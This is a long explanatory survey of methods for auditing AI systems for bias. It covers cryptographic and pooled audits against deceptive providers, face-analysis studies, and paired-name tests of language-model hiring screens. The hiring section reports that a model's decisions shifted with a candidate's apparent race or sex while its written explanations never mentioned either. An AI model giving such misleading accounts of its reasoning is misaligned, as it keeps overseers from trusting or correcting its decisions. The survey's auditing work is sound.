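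The method assumes that the website data are genuine and that the auditor knows how the two sources should correspond. On the second assumption, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the auditor can verify every API answer from the website, the website alone is enough for the audit and the API is only a convenience, so an auditor who needs the API can't fully verify it. In most real cases, the second source is probably too slow for the whole audit but good enough for a sample. Collecting the data requires custom software for each site, and the data may not count as legal evidence. A mismatch doesn't always indicate deception, since the company may have updated its system between the two collections.

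Several auditors can also pool their evidence. Biswas and colleagues designed Auditopus for bodies such as hospitals and employers, which hold real cases they can't share. Each auditor queries the system being audited with its own cases and passes on only four numbers, which are how many people it tested from each of two groups and how many in each group received a positive decision. The auditors then add up the counts. Averaging their separate gaps instead can give the wrong answer. Suppose one employer tests 90 men and 10 women and the system selects half of each, while another tests 10 men and 90 women and the system selects a tenth of each. Both find a gap of zero. Across both tests, though, the system selected 46 of 100 men and 14 of 100 women.

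Pooling is risky because some auditors may be working for the company. In a simple version with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make an unfair model look fair. Auditopus therefore runs in rounds with a fixed number of queries, and each auditor gives less weight to any colleague whose new counts don't fit their earlier ones. In tests with two language models, this reduced the error by up to 78% on average compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no model with a moderate or large disparity passed as fair, though models close to the threshold for fairness remained hard to judge.

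Auditopus adds negligible communication overhead, but someone has to approve the participants, and Biswas and colleagues assume that the dishonest ones don't coordinate. They also assume, without testing it, that the company can't distinguish the auditors' queries from ordinary traffic. This is plausible when the queries are real patient records or job applications from many organisations. Auditopus therefore protects the audit against dishonest auditors, but relies on realistic queries to protect it against a dishonest company.

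Cryptography can replace some of this trust with proof. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate cases, say 2,000. The company runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that doesn't reveal the answers but prevents the company from changing them later. The auditor then retrieves the answers to 400 cases by private information retrieval, an encrypted lookup that hides from the company which entries the auditor reads.

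A commitment shows that the answers are fixed, but they could still be the wrong answers. To connect them with the system in use, the auditor includes a few check cases whose true outputs are already known, for instance from the company's public service. If a share s of the answers is false, k check cases expose at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − u × s)ᵏ,

where u is the chance that the company can't recognise a check case as such. With 5% of the answers false and u at 0.8, 20 check cases detect the problem 56% of the time and 50 check cases 87% of the time.

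Godinot and colleagues calculate, for datasets on credit, reoffending and hate speech, that hiding the audited cases often doubles the chance of detection. They don't guarantee this gain, because their theorem gives a number of false answers that would be enough to pass the audit, and fewer might be enough. The protection is also weak for small groups. Where the smaller group made up 8% of the hate speech data, the chance of detection stayed very low even with 50 check cases. Each lookup takes about 0.03 seconds for a table with room for a billion yes-or-no answers, and the company doesn't have to alter its model. The main extra work for the company is running the model on the additional candidates.

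A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince others that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a protocol in which the company commits to one model, and the verifier holds a cryptographic fingerprint of each query and its output. At audit time the company proves that it has counted the people and the positive decisions in each group correctly, and that the statistical parity gap is below an agreed threshold. The verifier sees neither the model nor the queries. Because the audit uses queries the system actually answered, it also avoids the problem of unrepresentative inputs. But the proof covers only queries with a fingerprint, and it works only if each query states the person's group.

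According to Godinot and colleagues, cryptographic proofs of this kind typically need the company's active cooperation and can require a lot of computation. An alternative is secure hardware, in which a protected part of a processor certifies which program it ran. The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the company has to run its system on suitable machines.

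## Labelled tests through open interfaces: face analysis

Auditors can check face software's output against known facts about the person photographed. If a service labels a woman's face as male, it has made a mistake. Auditors have therefore relied on labelled tests, in which they collect photographs with known correct answers, record each person's group, send the photographs through a public API and compare the groups' error rates.

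Face analysis means guessing a trait, such as sex or age, from a face. Face recognition means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Companies often sell both, but a fault in one doesn't prove a fault in the other.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They first examined the test sets that other researchers were using. In IJB-A, a US government set designed to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the 500 people had lighter skin and only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women.

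They therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries where women held a large share of the seats and most people had either very dark or very light skin. The subjects were public figures, and their governments had posted the portraits under permissive licences. Most of the portraits had steady lighting and a frontal pose, which made the test easy.

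Buolamwini and Gebru grouped people by skin type instead of race because people who count as Black in the United States vary widely in skin colour and racial categories differ between countries. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. Three annotators labelled each portrait, and a surgical dermatologist decided the final skin type. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so a label that was wrong by one type usually left the person in the same group. The annotators judged sex from names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance, and used only two categories because the services did.

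In April and May 2017 they sent the portraits to Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. They picked Microsoft and IBM for their market share, and Face++ to see whether a service developed in China would have different weaknesses. None of the three companies described its training data or reported its accuracy on an existing test of sex classification. The table gives the percentage of faces that each service mislabelled.

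| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter-skinned people | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

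IBM's service mislabelled about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men, a gap far too large to be chance. Buolamwini and Gebru mistakenly call these error rates 1 − PPV. The rates are the share of each group's faces that were mislabelled, whereas the PPV for women is the share of faces labelled female that were women. Microsoft's PPV for women works out at about 96.5%, which the paper lists as the true positive rate.

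### Why the averages hid the gap

The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test set, because it is an average of the four groups' rates weighted by each group's share of the set. In IJB-A, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men. With that mix of people, IBM's overall error rate would be 5.1% instead of 12.1%, and Microsoft's would be 2.2% instead of 6.3%. If the companies had tested their products on such a set, IBM could honestly have reported about 95% accuracy and Microsoft about 98%.

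Breaking the results down by one trait at a time would also have misled people. Face++ mislabelled 16.5% of darker faces and 4.7% of lighter ones, but nearly all its errors on darker faces were on women. It mislabelled only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, a slightly lower rate than for lighter-skinned men. Across the three services, darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test set and between 61% and 72% of the mistakes.

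The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and pose and the widest range of skin types. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. Microsoft's service made no mistakes on anyone else. This subset included about 154 darker-skinned women but only 27 lighter-skinned women, too few to rule out a 10% error rate for the lighter-skinned group.

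They did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors. Darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the training data. The labelled test showed that the services failed darker-skinned women, but to find out why, an auditor would have to alter photographs one feature at a time or examine the training data.

### The retest

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies the results with the company names removed on 19 December 2017, and published the names in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018. They added Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition to the police, and Kairos, a small company that had responded publicly to the original study. The table gives error rates in percent.

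| Service | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 8.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 6.6 |

All three of the original companies released new versions within about six months of the notice. Each service's overall error rate fell, and the largest improvements were for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos mislabelled no lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women were close to the original three's 2017 rates.

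Raji and Buolamwini argue that the public audit caused the improvements. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is much weaker evidence. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also chose each of them for a particular reason rather than at random.

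It is even harder to show that naming the companies mattered. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice, around the time Buolamwini presented the study at a conference. IBM must have started work before the study publicly named it, though it knew that publication was coming. The audit probably prompted the fixes, but the retest can't show whether a private warning would have been enough.

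Outsiders can no longer repeat the original audit in full, because two of the three services it tested no longer offer sex classification. IBM left the face recognition market in June 2020 and shut down its API. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering sex classification, and existing customers had until mid-2023 to stop using it. Face++ kept the feature after the other two dropped it.

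### The companies' objections

IBM ran its own copy of the test on the new version of its system and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. The figures differ because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, whereas the auditors accepted whichever label had the higher score.

A customer who ignores uncertain answers will see fewer mistakes, but may also get fewer answers for some groups. In 2017, IBM's system gave confidence scores close to 1 for lighter faces and roughly 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A 99% threshold would therefore have excluded many more of the women, giving them no answer instead of a wrong one, which can also be unfair. A complete audit should report both the error rate and the share of faces without an answer. Raji and Buolamwini's audit was also incomplete in this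 respect, because it left out any face that a service failed to detect. The auditors also couldn't try other thresholds on Microsoft and Face++, because their APIs returned only a label.

Amazon objected that the retest had measured face analysis, while its police customers used face recognition, which works differently. The distinction is sound, and Raji and Buolamwini warn that improvements on one task may not carry over to another. According to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also urged caution about drawing conclusions from such studies.

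In her testimony to Congress, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) replied that face analysis can itself do harm, citing a report that IBM had supplied New York police with tools to search video for people by skin tone. Amazon's objection also doesn't show that face recognition is fair. That takes a direct test, and NIST's tests have found large gaps in recognition too.

### Washington State's testing law

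All these auditors depended on companies that happened to sell access to the public. The Washington State Legislature's *Performance differences across subpopulations* (2020), section 43.386.050 of the state's code, says that a state or local agency that deploys a face recognition service must require the provider to offer an API "or other technical capability" for independent tests. The tests can cover accuracy and unfair differences in performance between groups defined by visible characteristics, such as race, skin tone, sex, age or disability. They can also cover other protected characteristics if these can be determined objectively or the people in the test photographs report them.

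The provider chooses the means of access. It need not disclose proprietary data or increase the risk of cyberattacks, but it is responsible for minimising those risks. The section protects only "legitimate, independent, and reasonable" tests but doesn't define these words, so a provider could dispute an auditor's credentials or the number of queries. It also doesn't require the provider to run the tests at the threshold the agency uses, even though the threshold can determine the result.

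If a test finds "material unfair performance differences", the provider has 90 days from receiving the results to develop and implement a plan to reduce them. The section doesn't require a second test to check whether the plan worked, or require the agency to stop using the service in the meantime. The provider must receive the test data and methods in enough detail to reproduce the test. The section also doesn't require anyone to run a test or publish one, so a test could leave no public record.

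### NIST's tests on secret photographs

NIST tests face recognition software directly rather than through a public API. Developers send NIST their software free of charge, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers never see. *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, Romine's testimony to Congress in January 2020, summarised NIST's largest study of demographic differences. The study covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from the databases of the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI.

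A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. In one-to-one comparisons, such as a passport check, false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. When the software searched a database for one face, most algorithms made more false matches for women and African Americans, especially African American women. Some of the most accurate algorithms, however, had similar false match rates for these groups.

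The two kinds of error have different causes. NIST's page *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives depend strongly on the quality of the photograph, which suffers, for instance, when a camera underexposes dark skin. False positives differ between groups even in excellent photographs, possibly because the training data included too few people from some groups. In the 2019 study, some algorithms developed in Asia did not show the usual gap in false positives between Asian and white faces. This is consistent with the training-data explanation, which NIST did not test.

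Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the demographic gaps persisted in the latest one-to-one results. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) gave the example of an algorithm from the company Innovatrics, tested on men aged 20 to 35. At the same threshold, it wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs of Eastern European men and about one in 1,550 pairs of West African men.

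For database searches, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test with about 858,000 search photographs and a database of about 350,000 people. NIST doesn't have detailed records of ethnicity, so it sorts people by sex and region of birth. Its examples include a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and one about 19 times as high for West African women. They also include an algorithm for which no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

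NIST warns that these rates depend partly on who is in the database, because a larger group offers more chances of a false match. The database held about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women. If nearly all false matches are between people of the same sex and region, dividing each rate by the size of the group roughly corrects for this. The gap of 200 then shrinks to about 60, and the gap of 19 grows to about 50. A police force whose database has a different mix of people would see different gaps.

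Because NIST keeps its test photographs secret, developers can't easily game the results, but they choose which algorithms to submit. Romine noted that some of these are prototypes, which may not be available as finished products. An audit through a commercial API at least tests a product that customers can buy.

### The test of Britain's Police National Database

Police in the United Kingdom use the Police National Database to identify people in still images. An officer submits a photograph, and the software returns a list of the most similar faces on file. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5. The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned the test. The laboratory is independent of the police and Cognitec, but it had access that the public could not get, including about 180,000 custody photographs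 to search.

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who stated their own ethnicity and came mostly from agencies for actors and extras. It chose about 30,000 custody photographs for each combination of sex and three ethnic groups. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was also in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not in it.

The software's best match was the right person in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it also returns a best match when the person isn't in the database, and that match is always wrong. To limit these errors, the police can set a threshold so that the software returns only faces above a certain similarity score. The first four rows of the table give the percentage of searches for people who weren't in the database that still returned a face.

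| | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.04 | 11.6 |
| Asian people | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 43.7 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 26.8 |
| Black women | 0.0 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 71.6 |
| Correct matches found, all groups | 91.9 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.8 |

As in *Gender Shades*, a breakdown by one trait would have hidden much of the problem. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate for Black people was 5.5% overall, but 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The rate of 0.04% for white people probably reflects a single search, so a ratio based on it would be unreliable. The difference between the groups was still highly significant.

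The laboratory regards software as equitable if, among other possibilities, it makes no false matches at the threshold in use. By that standard, this program's false positive rates are fair at 0.9 and unfair at 0.8. But raising the threshold makes the software miss more people. At 0.9 it found 98% of the Asian people it should have found, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people, and these differences were also significant.

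A false match in such a search harms the person on file, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted photograph. The number of people harmed in each group therefore depends on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for every group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory kept the software's error rates the same but reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, those shares became 9% and 29%.

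Officers review the candidates, but the test did not measure how well they do this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors as of March 2026, so human review doesn't catch every false match.

The police were also using old software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and has updated the software several times since. NIST's results for a company's newest algorithm may therefore be a poor guide to what a police force uses. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the problem. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy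 commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

The Home Office has since said that it bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database. That phrase offers limited reassurance, because the laboratory also found no statistically significant difference in the old software's false positive rates at a threshold of 0.85, where it measured rates of 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes the laboratory's separate test of an algorithm from the company Idemia that is intended for a new national face matching service.

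### Test photographs and real ones

A labelled test measures errors on its own photographs, which are usually better than those in real use. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday pictures than on official portraits. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers took selfies and posed outdoors, sometimes in hats or sunglasses, but their faces were in focus and large, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Stills from a security camera are often much worse. Grother showed that images of only 32 by 24 pixels can get high similarity scores even when they show different people.

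Poor photographs may also change the gaps between groups. Bad lighting raises false negatives most for people whose skin the camera exposes badly, so a test on good portraits probably understates the disparity in false negatives. Some disparities can be found only with evidence from actual use. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and that federal regulators found more false positives in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

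An API test also leaves out whatever a customer builds around the service. Raji and Buolamwini compare the auditor to a developer trying out a component, not to the person whose face the finished application analyses. The developer may set a different threshold, combine the service's output with other data or ignore that output. A test covers only the groups in its test set. The six parliaments had few members of Asian descent, so the low error rates of 2018 are no evidence about Asian faces.

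### Training for the test

A company that knows the test set can improve its score without improving its product. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that the new versions may have fitted the parliamentary portraits too closely and may do worse on other faces. They had not given the set to any company or published it before the retest. But the original paper named the six countries, and the portraits were on government websites, so a company could rebuild the set. IBM did so to run its own version of the test.

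There is no direct evidence that any of the companies trained on the portraits. The best check would have been to run the new versions on fresh photographs of similar people, which Raji and Buolamwini recommend for future work. If a service did much worse on the fresh photographs than on the original portraits, the auditor would have reason to suspect that its developer had trained it for the test.

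Auditors can also keep their photographs secret, as NIST does. Under Washington's law, however, the provider must receive the data once a test finds unfair differences. The provider needs the data to check the finding and fix the fault, but could also train the next version on them. An auditor who wants to know whether the fix worked will therefore need a new set of labelled faces.

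## Changing one detail of the input: paired tests

Auditors can count the mistakes that face analysis software makes, but not those of a hiring program, because nobody can say what score a résumé deserves. They can instead use a paired test, which doesn't require knowing the right score. If two versions of a résumé differ only in the name or another signal of group membership, and chance can't explain the difference between the outputs, then the signal caused it.

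### Fictitious applications to large employers

The best example for such audits to follow is a study of human hiring. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They chose up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. For most of these jobs they sent four pairs of applications, usually a day or two apart so that employers would not notice. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers chose the other details, such as work history, at random, so the two applications in a pair differed in several ways, but these differences averaged out across thousands of pairs.

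Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap is still 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for the other details, which is too large to be due to chance. The impact ratio is 0.92, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. An employer can therefore satisfy the rule while its staff treat equally qualified people differently because of their names.

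Kline and colleagues sent most companies roughly 1,000 applications each, so they could also compare the companies with each other. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An auditor who pooled the companies' results would have found no sex discrimination. Pooling results from different language models can hide discrimination in the same way.

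### Language models in 2024

A large language model can score a résumé without training on past hiring decisions, so a researcher can set one up to screen applicants with a few lines of instructions. It can also score each version of a résumé with no record of the other, so the two versions can be identical apart from the signal. Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about race and sex.

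*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. A recruiter could use one to shortlist the résumés closest to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan put 120 first names on 554 résumés, always with the surname Williams, and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and female names in 11.1%. These are percentages of statistical tests, not of applicants, so they don't measure how large the advantage was.

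In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, each with a résumé and an interview transcript. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups, and asked eight language models for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates higher than white ones.

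Gaebler and colleagues also asked the models to state each candidate's race and sex. The answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases. Auditors need this check because a model that doesn't detect the signal will show no gap, even if it would treat groups differently when they are stated outright.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same test on fourteen models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white. For each candidate, the researchers asked the model for a yes-or-no decision on a telephone interview. In a second test, they compared men with women in the same way.

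The table shows eight of the models. A positive gap means white candidates, or men, got more yes answers. The last column gives the share of Black-white pairs in which one candidate got a yes and the other a no.

| Model | Yes answers (race test) | White minus Black, points (95% interval) | Men minus women, points | Split pairs (race test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 | 5.8% |
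| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 | 4.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 | 5.9% |

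Only the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names, by about as much as the human employers in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. Of the other thirteen models, seven clearly favoured Black names. Two more did so by a margin that is not significant after correcting for the number of models tested, and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the twelve newer models in the second test favoured women.

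All the race gaps pass the four-fifths rule, but the largest sex gap does not. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, answered yes for women 5.8 percentage points more often than for men. It answered yes for only about a quarter of candidates, so the men's rate was about 0.79 of the women's.

Gao and colleagues think the reversal reflects changes in the later stage of training, when developers teach a model how to behave. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any developer trained its models. Gaebler and colleagues had found that a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority candidates, so the result can differ even between tests of closely related models.

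### From raw answers to an average difference

The figures for GPT-3.5-turbo show how an auditor gets from individual answers to a gap with a margin of error. Count each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and subtract the Black candidate's score from the white candidate's in every pair. The difference is +1 in 953 pairs, −1 in 443 pairs and 0 in the remaining 22,628. The average difference is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points.

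The uncertainty depends on how much the differences vary from pair to pair. Squaring a difference of +1 or −1 gives 1, so the standard deviation is

s = √[ (953 + 443)/24,024 − 0.0212² ] = 0.240.

Dividing by 155, the square root of the number of pairs, gives a standard error of 0.00155, or 0.155 points. The 95% interval is 2.12 ± 1.96 × 0.155, or about 1.8 to 2.4 points. The four pairs written for one job advertisement are not independent. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole advertisements and got almost the same interval.

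Matching the candidates makes the test much more efficient, because differences between strong and weak résumés cancel out. With the same number of unrelated candidates in each group, the standard error would be about 0.26 points, and the auditor would need nearly three times as many candidates to reach the same precision. Even so, small audits can't detect gaps of this size, because with 100 pairs the margin of error would be almost 5 points in either direction.

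The same calculation works for scores on any scale. The auditor subtracts one score from the other in each pair, averages the differences, and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairs.

### Adding realistic job details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether a model that treats candidates equally in a simple test still does so when the instructions look more like an employer's. They changed the names on real résumés from information technology. Every prompt (the text given to the model) included an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompt contained little else, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

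They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Women also gained over men, generally by less. The largest gap in any condition was 12 points.

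The effects of details in the prompt were hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked the three commercial models to reason before answering, but it came back when they added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. Karvonen and Marks also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of the model's written explanations mentioned either.

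They suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description had caused the gap, but removing the phrases made little difference. The instructions against discrimination stayed in the prompt during that test, so they may still have contributed.

A finding of no bias therefore applies only to the prompt that was tested. Companies that sell screening software rarely publish their prompts, and auditors who query the underlying model with their own prompt are not testing the product. Karvonen and Marks's prompts were still simpler than real ones and typically lacked a detailed job description.

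### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from asking the models for different things. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, for two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher average estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899. Yet in the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's rate of yes answers was 1.85 points higher for women than for men. Both findings can be true, since a model could favour women for interviews and still suggest lower pay for them.

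The two studies also changed different details. Keita and colleagues added stereotyped wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When they used the same wording for both sexes on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior expert role. So part of the original gap came from the adjectives. Real applicants may well describe themselves in such terms, but an auditor who includes them does not test the effect of sex alone.

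Studies also report the size of a gap in ways that aren't comparable. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across all the models it covers, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than identical men. This figure is relative, so a model that hired 50% of the men would hire about 57% of the women, a gap of 7 percentage points. The average also includes old models such as LLaMA 13B, which in one condition was up to three times as likely to hire women.

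A small difference in scores can matter a great deal when an employer ranks candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on 2,976 pairs in a Japanese setting and found that female names raised the score by 0.162 points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.121 to 0.203. An employer who interviews everyone above a fixed score might rarely notice this difference. But if a model always gave women 0.162 points more, a woman would outrank an otherwise identical man every time. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) therefore includes a version of its test in which the model ranks three freelancers instead of scoring them one by one.

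The choice of names can reverse the result. Common names appear far more often than rare ones in a model's training data, so its output may reflect a name's frequency rather than the race it suggests. Wilson and Caliskan found that changing how they matched names by frequency could change whether Black or white names were favored in most tests. Using many names reduces the risk that a few unusual ones determine the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight groups, from a pool that earlier researchers built with voter and mortgage records.

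A comparison between two names can also miss the effect of having a name at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares named résumés with nameless copies. Some models scored the named résumés lower and others scored them higher, and the pattern varied with the job and the candidate's qualifications. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) advises against using the same model to write and score the test résumés, because it may give higher scores to writing in its own style.

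The results for newer models point mostly towards small advantages for women and for Black candidates in interview decisions, and larger ones under some realistic prompts. They don't support a general claim about "AI hiring", because the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model, the prompt and the output.

### Identical résumés, different scores

An auditor can also submit a résumé twice without changing anything. The campaign group Privacy International reports such a test on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026). According to the group's *Technical Annex* (2026), staff opened free trial accounts as an employer and created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. One staff member then applied for each role as ten candidates with the same résumé.

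On both platforms, identical résumés received different scores. On Talenteria the differences were large enough to change a rejection into an interview. The group had set the thresholds itself, rejecting candidates who scored below 6 out of 10 and interviewing those between 6 and 9, so an employer with different thresholds might see more or fewer reversals. The résumés that ChatGPT wrote from the job listing left out the names of employers and universities, yet they scored higher than the staff members' own.

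Talenteria (2026) accepted in its reply that scores could vary somewhat and pointed out that human reviewers also disagree. It said it had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to the GPT-5 family, made its scoring criteria more specific to each job and let recruiters override the scores. Only a repeat of the trial could show whether identical résumés now get the same score. The trial used two people's real careers, which is enough to prove that the scores varied but not to estimate how many applicants this affects.

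Privacy International changed no signal of race or sex, so its trial is evidence of inconsistent scoring, not discrimination. Inconsistent scoring is unfair to individuals but can affect all groups equally, whereas discrimination is a systematic difference between groups. Auditors who submit each pair only once can confuse the two, because the difference between a man's score and a woman's may be no larger than the difference between two scores for the same résumé.

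Gao and colleagues, for example, found no significant race gap for GPT-oss-120b, but the model gave different answers to the two candidates in 11.7% of pairs. Only 13% of its answers were yes, and nearly half of those went to a candidate whose match got a no. The researchers used a setting meant to make answers repeatable, so the names may have caused these reversals without either race gaining overall. But Keita and colleagues note that identical requests can still return different outputs, and Gao and colleagues report no test with unchanged profiles.

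An auditor can resubmit unchanged résumés to tell whether different decisions within a pair come from the name or from instability in the system. Suppose 12% of pairs get different decisions when the name changes. If 11% also do when nothing changes, almost all the variation is instability. If only 2% do, the names matter, and the auditor can check whether one group gets the better decision more often in those pairs.

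Some changes to a résumé, such as its file format, should not affect its score. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two systems that predict job seekers' personalities. Both often gave a person substantially different profiles depending on whether the input was a résumé or a LinkedIn page. The two can contain different facts, but the vendors treated them as interchangeable. Crystal also frequently scored the same résumé differently as a PDF and as plain text, which is harder to defend.

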